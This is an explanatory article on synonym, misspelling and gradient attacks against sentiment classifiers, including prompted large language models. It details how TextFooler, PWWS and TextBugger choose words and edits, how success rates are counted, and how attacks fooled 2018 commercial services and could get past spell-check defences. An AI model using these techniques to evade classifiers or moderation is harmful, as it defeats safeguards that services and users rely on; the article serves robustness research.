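# Synonym, misspelling and gradient attacks on large language models used as sentiment classifiers

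## What does it mean to attack a sentiment classifier, and how is success counted?

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. Shops and film sites use it to sort reviews, and researchers have long used it to test language software because the answer is a single word and large collections of labelled reviews already exist. An adversarial attack on a sentiment classifier is a procedure that edits a review until the classifier's answer changes, though a human reader's would not. The best-known programs for this date from 2017 to 2019. TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms, TextBugger misspells some words and replaces others, and HotFlip chooses its edits using the classifier's gradients (the derivatives that show how the model's error responds to a change in its input). Researchers designed all four to attack models trained for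 one classification task. Today the classifier is often a large language model that the user has not trained for the task, only prompted to name the sentiment.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library of the same name, gives a short example. A classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When the TextFooler attack changed "perfect" to "spotless", the classifier rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

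The paper that introduced TextFooler turns this into a definition. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write F for the classifier, X for the original text and X_adv for the edited one, and set two conditions:

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X)  and  Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

The first condition is that the prediction changes, and the second is that the edited text stays close to the original. Sim scores the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker accepts.

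Neither condition involves the correct answer. Jin and colleagues also want human readers to classify the text as before and the sentence to read naturally, but a program cannot consult a reader at every step, so it must use an automatic similarity score instead. Under the strict definition, an adversarial example is a text edited so that the classifier changes its answer although the correct answer stays the same. An edit can satisfy the formula without meeting this definition, and an automatic count will still record it as a success.

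### Why text is harder to perturb than images

The idea of an adversarial attack came from image recognition. TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* (NLP is natural language processing) shows a picture of a pig that a classifier takes for an airliner after a little well-chosen noise is added, though the altered picture looks the same as the original. Edits to text, by contrast, are visible unless they only replace characters with look-alikes.

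Attacks on text also face a mathematical difficulty, which Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) describe in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. Image attacks follow the gradient in small steps, such as making a pixel 1% brighter, but there are no small steps between words. An attacker can convert each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places words from similar contexts near one another, and look for replacements nearby. This helps only to a degree, because nearby words include opposites like "fast" and "slow", which appear in the same contexts, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*.

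The central difficulty with sentiment is that an edit can change the correct answer. If "good" is replaced with "bad" in "a good film", the classifier *should* change its answer. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) names sentiment analysis among the tasks that need special care, because an edit that changes the correct output along with the prediction exposes no fault in the classifier.

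Attack designers use two notions of closeness between the original text and the altered one. Some require visual similarity, meaning that only a few characters change and the changes look like typing errors. Others require semantic similarity, meaning that the new text paraphrases the old one. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that leading attacks lacked a shared definition of success. They proposed four linguistic constraints that a valid example should meet, including preserved meaning and correct grammar.

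### The reviews and the classifiers

Four public datasets recur in these experiments, all with two classes. MR, also known as Rotten Tomatoes, consists of single sentences from film reviews, and SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has short sentences of the same kind. IMDB holds whole film reviews. Yelp holds whole reviews of businesses, labelled negative if they gave one or two stars and positive if they gave four or five. Jin and colleagues give average lengths of 20 words for MR, 152 for Yelp and 215 for IMDB. Alzantot and colleagues put the IMDB average at 229, but cut the reviews to 100 words for their experiments.

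A smaller percentage of altered words can mean more changed words when the text is longer. Against BERT, TextFooler altered 16.7% of the words in an MR sentence, or about 3 words, and 6.1% of those in an IMDB review, or about 13 words. The attack also sent the classifier far more queries for the longer texts, an average of 1,134 compared with 166.

A fine-tuned classifier is a general language model whose weights a developer has adjusted on labelled examples of the task, about 9,000 sentences in the case of MR. It returns only a score for each class. To use a prompted classifier, the user puts the review into a prompt template, without training the model on the task's labels. The template contains an instruction, an answer format and perhaps some solved examples. The answer comes from the label words, such as "positive" and "negative", in the model's output. Users typically choose an instruction-tuned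 model, which its developers have trained further to follow requests in ordinary language.

The same model can behave quite differently in the two roles. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, both fine-tuned and zero-shot (prompted without solved examples). They used their own synonym attack, with at most 100 queries per text.

| Dataset | Success against prompted Qwen2.5 | Success against fine-tuned Qwen2.5 |
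|---|---|---|
| MR | 44.1% | 32.1% |
| SST-2 | 52.6% | 29.6% |
| Yelp | 16.1% | 3.9% |

The rate for a fine-tuned classifier therefore poorly predicts the rate for a prompted one, even when both use the same underlying model. The Yelp figures are probably low partly because of the query limit. The average Yelp review has more than 100 words, so an attacker limited to 100 queries cannot test every word.

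### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has the model itself and can compute gradients, which HotFlip needs. With score-based access, which TextFooler uses, the attacker can only submit texts and read back a probability for each class. If an edit lowers the probability of "positive" from 99% to 80%, the label stays the same, but the attacker knows the edit helped and can build on it. With hard-label access, the attacker sees only the label and can't tell an edit that nearly changed it from one that had no effect.

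Terms for the attacker's access vary between papers. Many, including *SEP-Attack* (2026), call score-based access "soft-label". "Black-box" can mean either score-based or hard-label access. Alzantot and colleagues use it for an attack that relies on confidence scores throughout, while Liang and colleagues use it for one that receives only labels. The difference in access also complicates comparisons between attacks. *LBA* (2026) compares hard-label attacks with TextFooler and TextBugger, but has to give those two confidence scores because they cannot run without them. Whether an attacker can get probabilities from a prompted model depends on the provider's interface.

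### Counting successes

Suppose an experimenter tests N texts. The classifier labels C of them correctly before any editing, and the attack then flips S of those C. Three measures follow:

- clean accuracy = C / N
- accuracy under attack = (C − S) / N
- attack success rate = S / C

Accuracy under attack therefore equals clean accuracy multiplied by (1 − attack success rate).

If a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 reviews correctly, its clean accuracy is 95%. If an attack then flips 380 of those 950 labels, the attack's success rate is 380/950, or 40%. The classifier still labels 570 of the 1,000 reviews correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 57%.

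The success rate excludes the 50 reviews that the classifier got wrong before the attack. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) explains that an attack can't cause an error the model already makes, and that leaving such items out means the rate starts from zero. The TextAttack library also skips items the model already gets wrong. Its documentation reports a real run of DeepWordBug, a misspelling attack, against an LSTM (an older type of neural network) on 200 Rotten Tomatoes sentences. The LSTM got 43 wrong before the attack. The attack flipped 128 of the other 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The LSTM still classified 29 of the 200 sentences correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 14.5%.

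Either of these numbers can mislead without the other. Suppose a second classifier is less accurate than the first but harder to fool. It gets only 600 of the 1,000 reviews right, and the attack makes it misclassify 30 of those. Its accuracy under attack is also 57%, but the success rate against it is 5%.

Papers also calculate the success rate differently. In the invented case, dividing the 380 flips by the 950 reviews classified correctly before the attack gives 40%, while dividing by all 1,000 reviews gives 38%. Counting every wrong answer after the attack, including the 50 that were wrong before it, gives 43% of all reviews. The gap between these figures widens as clean accuracy falls.

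Some papers report S / C but describe it differently. Alzantot and colleagues drew 1,000 IMDB reviews from those their model already classified correctly, so their 97% success rate is S / C. Calculating accuracy under attack also requires the model's 90% test accuracy, which suggests a figure near 3%. Jin and colleagues define success as the number of wrong predictions divided by the total number of adversarial examples, but their results fit S / C. On Yelp, their LSTM's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 2.1%, and dividing that drop of 93.9 points by 96.0 gives the 97.8% they report.

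### The four parts of an attack

A success rate also depends on what the attacker was allowed to do. Morris and colleagues built the TextAttack library around a four-part description of attacks that makes these permissions explicit.

- The *goal function* decides whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack wants any wrong label and a targeted attack wants a particular one; with only two classes, as Roth and colleagues note, these are equivalent.
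- The *constraints* decide which edits are valid. They may cap the share of words changed, require a replacement to be the same part of speech, or set a minimum similarity.
- The *transformation* generates candidate edits, for instance a list of near-synonyms for a word.
- The *search method* decides which candidates to try, in what order, and which to keep.

In the "spotless" example, the goal was to get any label other than positive. The transformation generated words close in meaning to "perfect", the constraints removed unsuitable ones, and the search found the swap that flipped the label. TextFooler, PWWS, TextBugger and HotFlip all have the same untargeted goal but differ in their transformations, constraints and search methods.

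The constraints and any limit on queries make up the perturbation budget. A success rate is hard to interpret without this budget. For example, Alzantot and colleagues let their attack change at most 20% of the words in a review, and they say a higher cap would raise the success rate but lower the average quality of the texts.

The same attack can produce different success rates when different researchers run it. Morris and colleagues list 85.0% for the original TextFooler experiment against BERT on IMDB, and 100% for their own version. They tested only 100 reviews and used a different trained copy of BERT, so the gap can't be attributed to the code alone. On MR, where they used 1,000 sentences, the two figures are much closer, at 86.7% and 88.7%.

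For classification, the library requires a model that takes text and returns an array of scores. A fine-tuned classifier already does this, but a prompted model produces words, which someone must convert into labels or scores before any of the attacks can start.

### When "LLM" means BERT

Papers use the term "large language model" for different sorts of classifier. *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) uses it for the five models it tests: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ALBERT and XLNet. Each was already fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and none received an instruction. The BERT that Jin and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the small Qwen model above.

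Vitorino and colleagues attacked models on Rotten Tomatoes sentences and reported the misclassification rate, which is the share of texts that the model got wrong. An attack that takes replacement words from BERT produced rates of 80 to 100%, keyboard-style typing errors produced 50 to 90%, and swaps from a predefined checklist produced 10 to 40%. They do not say how many texts they attacked or whether the rates include texts the model already got wrong before the attack. All fifteen rates are multiples of ten, as they would be with ten texts per test, so small differences between the models deserve little weight.

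Testing more texts would make these figures more precise, but they would still not measure how a prompted model responds to the same edits. The quickest way to check whether a paper on "LLMs" tested prompted models is to look for the prompt. If there is none, the experiment almost certainly used fine-tuned classifiers.

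## How do TextFooler and PWWS choose which words to replace?

TextFooler and PWWS both swap words for synonyms until the classifier's label flips, and both need only the classifier's output scores. Neither can try every possible edit. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that a text with W replaceable words and T synonyms for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 edited versions. Ten replaceable words with 50 synonyms each give about 10^17 versions.

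TextFooler and PWWS both rank the words once, using the original text, then go down the ranking one word at a time without returning to earlier words. TextFooler ranks each word by how far the classifier's score falls when the word is removed. PWWS combines a similar measure with how far the score falls when the word is replaced by the synonym that lowers it most, so it has to test the synonyms before ranking the words.

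### TextFooler: ranking by deletion

To measure how important a word is, Jin and colleagues delete it and send the shortened text to the classifier. Write F_Y(X) for the classifier's score for the correct label Y on the original text X, and X∖w for the text without the word w. If the deletion leaves the label unchanged, the importance of w is the fall in the score:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to another one, Z, the formula adds the rise in the score for Z:

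I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

Suppose a classifier rates a review 96% positive. Deleting one word lowers this to 80%, so that word's importance is 0.16. Deleting a different word instead lowers it to 40%, which changes the label to negative. That word's importance is the 0.56 fall in the positive score plus the 0.56 rise in the negative score, or 1.12.

With only two classes, whose scores add up to 1, the extra term doubles the importance of any word whose deletion flips the label. This cannot change the ranking, because deleting such a word already lowers the correct label's score more than deleting any word that leaves the label unchanged. The term can matter only with three or more classes, such as news topics. TextAttack's code leaves it out and ranks words only by how much their deletion lowers the correct label's score, which gives the same order when the classes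 are positive and negative.

After ranking the words, TextFooler removes stop words, which are common function words such as "the" and "when". Jin and colleagues do this to protect the grammar, but it also prevents the attack from reversing the sentiment of "not good" by replacing "not". The stop-word list in TextAttack's version, taken from the public TextFooler code, includes "not", "no", "never" and "nothing".

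### Why TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings

TextFooler then takes the most important remaining word, looks up its 50 nearest neighbours in a table of word embeddings, and keeps those with a cosine similarity to the original word above 0.7. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Ordinary embeddings would be a poor source of synonyms, because they place opposites close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive" as the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings. An attack using this list could replace "expensive" with "inexpensive" and turn a complaint about a restaurant into praise.

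Counter-fitting corrects embeddings after their original training. It needs a list of known antonyms and a list of known synonyms, and it adjusts the embeddings to reduce the sum of three penalties. With d for the distance between two words, defined as 1 minus their cosine similarity, the penalties are:

- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the words apart until they are at right angles
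- for each pair of synonyms, d itself, which pulls the words together
- for each pair of words that were close neighbours at the start, any increase in d, which preserves what the embeddings had learned from ordinary text

Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for counter-fitting, which took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The method suits TextFooler's similarity threshold of 0.7, because antonyms pushed to a distance of 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.

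The correction is incomplete, though. Mrkšić and colleagues examined 17 word pairs whose similarity the embeddings had badly misjudged. Counter-fitting corrected eight of them, including "north" and "south", and five of the eight were on neither list. It did not correct "bride" and "groom" or "breakfast" and "dinner", which remained too similar.

TextFooler also uses a single embedding for each word, whatever the word's sense in the sentence. Jin and colleagues report that it changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is close to one sense of "show", but not the sense used here.

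### TextFooler: filtering and replacing

Two checks remove unsuitable neighbours. The first keeps only words with the same part of speech as the original, which would exclude the verb "afford" as a replacement for "expensive". The second puts each remaining candidate into the text and measures how similar the new sentence is to the original. Jin and colleagues measure this with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a single embedding, and discard candidates that score below the threshold ε. Without this second check, the attack succeeded against BERT more often, but the edited texts were less similar to the originals.

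TextFooler then substitutes each remaining candidate into the text and runs the classifier on the result. If any candidates flip the label, the attack chooses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. If no candidate lowers the score, it leaves the word unchanged. The attack fails if it has tried every word in the ranking without flipping the label.

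According to notes in TextAttack's version, the released code accepts neighbours with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, although the paper gives 0.7. If the published results came from that code, the attacker had more synonyms to choose from than the paper suggests. TextAttack's version also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. Jin and colleagues list an example of the kind of error this can cause, in which "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle".

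According to the same notes, the original code for the sentence-similarity check omits a division by π when it converts the angle between two sentence embeddings into a score. A nominal threshold of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to about 0.84 on the correctly scaled measure, so the check is stricter than it looks. It is looser in other respects, since TextAttack's version skips texts of fewer than 15 words, although MR sentences average only 20. That version also compares each candidate with the text as edited so far, as Jin and colleagues' pseudocode does, so small shifts in meaning can add up.

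### PWWS: finding the best substitute

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. PWWS finds synonyms in WordNet, a database of English word meanings and the relations between them, so it doesn't need a similarity threshold.

For named entities, such as people, places and organisations, PWWS adds one more candidate. It takes the most frequent entity of the same type from a labelled dataset, counting only entities that never occur in texts with the correct label. If a positive review mentions Paris, for example, the extra candidate is the most common place name that never appears in positive reviews. A classifier may well have learned to associate such a name with negative reviews.

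These swaps can alter more than names. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a reviewer complains about a film and writes "i gave this movie 1/10!". PWWS changed only the score, from "1/10" to "7", and the classifier's prediction went from negative with 82.77% confidence to positive with 89.77%. This was almost certainly an entity swap, since the other attacks in the example also changed several different numbers to 7. The rest of the review is still hostile, but the reviewer's score is now much better.

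Once PWWS has its candidates for a word, it tries each of them in the original text. With P(y | x) for the classifier's probability of the correct label y, and x′ for the text with one candidate in place, the best substitute is the candidate that gives the largest drop:

ΔP* = max over candidates of [P(y | x) − P(y | x′)]

TextAttack's version omits the entity swap because the swap requires the full dataset and the correct labels in advance. Its only constraints are that the attack may not change the same word twice or change stop words. It doesn't check part of speech or similarity, so the attack can use a WordNet synonym for a different sense of the word.

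WordNet's synonyms can be odd. For comparison, Ren and colleagues ran other attacks that also drew on WordNet, and one of them changed "story" to "taradiddle", "nose" to "nozzle", and, in a remark that the film was well shot, "shot" to "hit".

### PWWS: setting the order

PWWS next measures each word's saliency, meaning how much the classifier relies on it. Instead of deleting the word, it replaces it with a token that stands for an unknown word. If x̂ is the resulting text, the saliency of word i is:

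S_i = P(y | x) − P(y | x̂_i)

In practice this is close to TextFooler's measure. When Yoo and colleagues ran the same attack with each ranking, the success rates were about equal.

The two attacks differ in what they do with this number. PWWS passes the saliencies through a softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplies each weight by the drop from the word's best substitute:

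H_i = [exp(S_i) / Σ_k exp(S_k)] × ΔP*_i

It sorts the words by H, from highest to lowest, and makes the chosen substitutions in that order until the label changes.

The softmax limits how much saliency can affect the order. Every saliency is the same starting probability minus a number between 0 and 1, so two saliencies can differ by at most 1, and one word's weight can be at most e (about 2.7) times another's. The drops in probability can differ by a much larger factor, since one synonym may lower the probability by 0.5 and another by 0.005. PWWS therefore orders words mainly by how much their best synonyms lower the probability, and saliency determines the order when those drops are similar.

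TextAttack's code multiplies the weight by the total probability of the wrong labels after the swap, whereas the paper uses the drop in the probability of y. This adds 1 − P(y | x) to the second factor for every word, which has little effect when the classifier starts out 99% sure but can change the order when it starts out 60% sure. A word with no synonyms gets a score of 0 and goes last.

The original PWWS also chooses every substitute before it makes the first edit, whereas TextFooler tests a word's candidates in the text with any earlier edits in place.

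### One review through both attacks

Suppose a classifier rates the review "A funny film with a superb cast" 96% positive. The numbers in this example are invented. Assume that replacing a word with an unknown token has the same effect as deleting it, and that both attacks find the same synonyms. The softmax covers only the four content words. Including the stop words would shrink those four weights by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

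| Word | Positive score without the word | Importance or saliency | Best substitute | Positive score after the swap | Drop | Softmax weight | Weight × drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.62 | 0.34 | splendid | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.301 | 0.009 |
| funny | 0.76 | 0.20 | laughable | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.262 | 0.136 |
| cast | 0.93 | 0.03 | ensemble | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.221 | 0.004 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.01 | picture | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.216 | 0.002 |

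TextFooler starts with "superb", which has the highest importance. Suppose its neighbours are "splendid", "excellent" and "superbly". The part-of-speech check removes the adverb "superbly", and the other two pass the similarity check. With "excellent" the positive score rises to 0.97, and with "splendid" it falls to 0.93. Neither flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "splendid", which gives the lower score, and moves on to "funny".

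TextFooler's candidates to replace "funny" are "comical" and "laughable". In "A funny film with a splendid cast", where "splendid" is already a replacement, they lower the positive score to 0.45 and 0.30 respectively, so either would flip the label. TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closer in meaning to the original. If that is "comical", the result is "A comical film with a splendid cast".

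PWWS first chooses "laughable" as the substitute for "funny", because it lowers the positive score to 0.44, whereas "comical" would leave it at 0.60. No synonym of "superb" lowers the score much, so PWWS starts with "funny". The attack stops after this one edit, with "A laughable film with a superb cast".

PWWS changed fewer words, but its edit is arguably worse, because "laughable" is usually an insult, whereas a comical film may well be good. PWWS's rules are only partly responsible for this choice. TextFooler would also have chosen "laughable" if it had started with "funny", since no other replacement would have flipped the label.

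Ren and colleagues give a real example of this swap, in a review that calls a film "funny as hell" and highly recommends it. When PWWS changed "funny" to "laughable", the classifier's prediction went from 96.72% positive to 74.78% negative. The edited review still recommended the film, so a reader would probably still call it positive. In Ren and colleagues' human evaluation, crowd workers correctly labelled 93% of one set of edited IMDB reviews, compared with 98% of the originals, which suggests that most edits did not change the sentiment for a reader.

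### The original results

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT and two older designs, an LSTM and a convolutional neural network (CNN), using 1,000 test texts from each dataset. Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on IMDB against a CNN and a bidirectional LSTM (which reads the text in both directions), but not against BERT.

| Attack | Dataset and classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed |
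|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | MR, BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| TextFooler | IMDB, BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| TextFooler | IMDB, LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| TextFooler | IMDB, CNN | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| PWWS | IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 84.86% | 2.00% | 3.38% |
| PWWS | IMDB, CNN | 86.55% | 5.50% | 3.81% |

TextFooler's attack success rate against BERT is about 87% on MR and 85% on IMDB. The rate for PWWS is about 98% against the bidirectional LSTM and 94% against the CNN. None of these figures comes from a prompted classifier.

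The table doesn't show which attack is stronger, because the attacks were tested on different trained copies of the classifier, with different clean accuracies, and they use different synonyms and checks. An attack can score higher because it searches better, has better synonyms, or has looser constraints, so TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly.

Yoo and colleagues make this objection to a comparison in the TextFooler paper. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler had a 99.7% success rate against an LSTM on IMDB, compared with 97.0% for the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues. But the earlier attack filtered its edits with a language model, while TextFooler used the sentence encoder. The 2.7-point difference is therefore weak evidence of which search is better.

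### How much the order matters

To test the effect of the ranking, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of words, keeping the rest of the method and the share of changed words the same. On MR, the random version reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 68.3%, while the full attack reduced it to 11.5%. The success rate was about 21% with random words and 87% with ranked ones. The random version was also weak on a dataset of news topics, where BERT's accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 12.5% under the full attack.

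The gap is so large partly because both versions had to change the same share of words. A random attack makes many of its edits to words that hardly affect the classifier, and here it could not compensate with more edits. Yoo and colleagues removed that limit when they attacked BERT on 500 MR sentences, letting each attack continue until the label flipped or the words ran out. They kept the synonyms and checks the same for every ranking, and ran the comparison with three sources of synonyms: counter-fitted embeddings, WordNet, and HowNet, a database that describes words by basic units of meaning. Each cell gives the success rate, with the average share of words changed in brackets.

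| Source of synonyms | Random order | Order by deletion | PWWS order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 17.6% (10.1%) | 17.0% (9.6%) | 21.0% (7.4%) |
| HowNet | 48.8% (9.9%) | 53.6% (7.7%) | 73.6% (6.2%) |
| WordNet | 53.4% (17.3%) | 54.0% (14.6%) | 58.2% (10.8%) |

The rates are well below Jin and colleagues' 87%, at least partly because Yoo and colleagues set strict similarity thresholds. With both counter-fitted embeddings and WordNet, ranking words by the effect of deleting them did no better than random order; the differences of 0.6 points amount to three sentences out of 500. An MR sentence contains few replaceable words, so an attack that is allowed to keep replacing words soon reaches the important ones in any order. Ranking did reduce the number of edits, because an attack in random order changes other words first.

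On longer texts, random order can do much worse than order by deletion. On Yelp reviews with synonyms from HowNet, random order succeeded against BERT 72.3% of the time, compared with 91.9% for order by deletion. With synonyms from WordNet, the rates were almost equal, at 53.9% and 54.3%. Jin and colleagues' result of 68.3% is therefore best read as the effect of random edits when the number of edits is fixed, rather than as evidence that an attack without a ranking must fail.

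The PWWS paper points to a similar conclusion. One of Ren and colleagues' comparison attacks replaced words with random synonyms and left the CNN with 45.36% accuracy on IMDB. Another replaced words in reading order, without ranking them, but used the most damaging synonym for each. This reduced accuracy to 10.00%, and adding PWWS's ranking reduced it to 5.50%. Most of the damage thus came from choosing the right synonym. The ranking mainly reduced the share of words changed, from 15.06% to 3.81%.

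PWWS makes fewer edits but needs more queries, because it tests every synonym of every word before its first edit. In Yoo and colleagues' HowNet experiment on MR, successful attacks averaged 205 queries with the PWWS order and 59 with order by deletion. A simpler greedy search, which has no fixed ranking and retests every possible replacement after each edit, succeeded 78.6% of the time with 214 queries. Across their 15 experiments, PWWS used more queries than the greedy search in eight, yet the greedy search's success rate was 2.5% higher on average. Yoo and colleagues therefore question whether the PWWS ranking is worth using, since an attacker can rank words by deletion when queries are scarce and use the greedy search when they are plentiful.

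## How do misspelling attacks such as TextBugger work?

A misspelling attack changes a word's spelling instead of replacing it with a synonym, on the assumption that a reader will still recognise "folish" as "foolish" but a classifier will not. TextBugger, which Li, Ji and colleagues introduced in *TEXTBUGGER* (2018), tries four kinds of misspelling and one kind of word replacement on each word it attacks, and keeps whichever lowers the classifier's confidence most.

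### Five edits to one word

Li and colleagues use "foolish" as one of their examples.

| Edit | Result | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish | Only in words shorter than six characters |
| Delete a letter | folish | Never the first or last letter |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | fooilsh | Never the first or last letter, and only in words longer than four letters |
| Substitute a character | fo0lish | A look-alike, such as 0 for o, or a neighbour on the keyboard, such as n for m |
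| Substitute the word | silly | One of the five nearest neighbours in a table of embeddings |

The TextBugger paper limits the length of words that can have a space inserted, to avoid splitting a long word into two real ones. Its own example, "foolish", has seven letters, which is over the limit.

Li and colleagues noticed that some embeddings place "worst" close to "better", so they took their substitute words from GloVe, whose neighbours they described as semantically similar. But GloVe has the same fault, as its neighbours for "expensive" showed. Replacing a word with one of its GloVe neighbours can therefore reverse a reviewer's opinion, which a misspelling rarely does.

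TextBugger also edits stop words, which TextFooler leaves alone, because Li and colleagues saw that these words affect predictions too.

### Choosing the word and the edit

With white-box access, TextBugger ranks the words using the Jacobian matrix. This is a table of derivatives, one for each combination of word and class, that show how the confidence in a class responds to a small change in a word's representation. If F_y(x) is the confidence in the correct class y for the text x, the importance of the word x_i is:

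C(x_i) = ∂F_y(x) / ∂x_i

The attacker can compute these derivatives for all the words at once, without deleting words one at a time. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers, so its derivative is also a list. A program has to reduce that list to a single score before it can sort the words.

With score-based access, TextBugger has to spend queries instead, and saves some by looking for important sentences first:

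1. It splits the review into sentences and submits each one separately.
2. It drops any sentence that gets a different label from the whole review, and sorts the rest by the classifier's confidence in that label.
3. Starting with the top sentence, it ranks the words by deletion, as TextFooler does, and attacks them in that order.
4. If the review's label has not changed by the end of the sentence, it moves on to the next one.

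For a review of 200 words in ten equal sentences, ranking every word by deletion takes 200 queries. TextBugger uses ten queries to rank the sentences and 20 to rank the words in the first sentence it attacks, and it may never have to rank the words in the others. This saving disappears on MR, where each text is a single sentence.

Both versions choose the edit in the same way. TextBugger tries each candidate edit in the text and measures how far the classifier's confidence in the correct class falls. Suppose a classifier is 95% sure that a review is negative, and that replacing "foolish" with "folish" lowers this to 80%, with "fo0lish" to 70% and with "silly" to 93%. TextBugger keeps "fo0lish" if the other two edits lower the confidence less than "fo0lish" does.

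TextBugger picks the most damaging edit before it checks whether the edited review is still similar enough to the original. Li and colleagues measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses, and set the threshold at 0.8. If the similarity is 0.8 or lower, the attack fails. TextFooler would discard the candidate and try another, but TextBugger does not try a milder edit.

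### Results against the services of 2018

Li and colleagues attacked ten sentiment classifiers, most of them commercial online services. The table gives their IMDB results for the four largest companies. The last column shows the success rate after they passed the edited reviews through a Microsoft spell checker.

| Service | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Words changed | Success after spell check |
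|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Microsoft | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| IBM | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Google | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |

In an IMDB review of average length, 1.2% is two or three words. One example review calls a film terrible and its script weak. Amazon's service rated it 100% negative, then 89% positive after three edits, one of which changed "weak" to "wea k". The paper's figures for the share of words changed are not always consistent. For Microsoft's service on MR, the figure is 7% in the text and 4.2% in a table.

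These rates are out of date. Li and colleagues reported the problem to the companies, which replied that they would fix it in their next versions.

The spell-check results suggest that most of the successes depended on misspellings, since the checker corrected fewer than 10% of the word substitutions. But spell checking probably protects less than these results imply, because the attacker chose the edits without knowing that a spell checker would be used. An attacker who could query the whole system, including the checker, would keep only the edits that got through.

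Li and colleagues also attacked their own logistic regression, CNN and LSTM models with white-box access. TextBugger succeeded on 80% to 95% of texts, while altering 10% of the words at random succeeded on less than 3%. A classifier that is almost never misled by accidental typos can therefore still fail when an attacker chooses which words to misspell.

TextBugger's edits had little effect on how people labelled the texts. Crowd workers gave the original label to 94.9% of the edited texts and 95.5% of the unedited ones. The sample mixed film reviews with online comments from a test of toxicity detection. The workers noticed 30.1% of the errors that TextBugger had added, and inserted spaces were the easiest to spot.

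### The original explanation: unknown words

According to Li and colleagues, the attack works because classifiers of the time used a dictionary of whole words, with one embedding per word. There are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, and a dictionary holds only a tiny fraction of them, so almost any misspelling of "foolish" falls outside it. The classifier then gives the misspelled word the same embedding as every other unknown word.

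That embedding carries no information about foolishness, so misspelling the word has much the same effect as deleting it. Ranking words by the effect of deleting them therefore suits the attack well.

### What subword tokenisation changes

BERT and later language models use a fixed vocabulary of common words and word fragments, called tokens, instead of a dictionary of whole words. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into these tokens. "Foolish" might be a single token, while "folish" might become "fol" and "ish". Each fragment has an embedding that the model learned in training, so the model still receives some information about the misspelled word, but in an unfamiliar form.

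BERT has an unknown-word token for characters outside its vocabulary. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) counted how often various attacks trigger this token in fine-tuned BERT models. On SST-2, the token appeared in 28.99% of the texts that TextBugger edited. The look-alike characters are probably the cause, since the version of TextBugger the researchers ran takes some of them from other alphabets. For example, it replaced the first "a" in "charming" with the nearly identical "ɑ".

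DeepWordBug, which only misspells words, never triggered the unknown-word token, yet it succeeded on 81.39% of the same dataset. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran a more direct test with their own misspelling attack, Charmer, on the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. About 11% of the edited texts contained the unknown-word token. When the researchers banned the characters that triggered it, the success rate stayed at 97.68%. A misspelling can therefore work without producing an unknown word, even against BERT. Many newer models have no unknown words, because their tokenisers can represent a rare character as bytes.

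*TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, reports that tokenisers which keep words whole tend to be affected more by noise, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into an unfamiliar combination of fragments. Tokenisers that use smaller pieces split the word more consistently, whether or not it contains the error.

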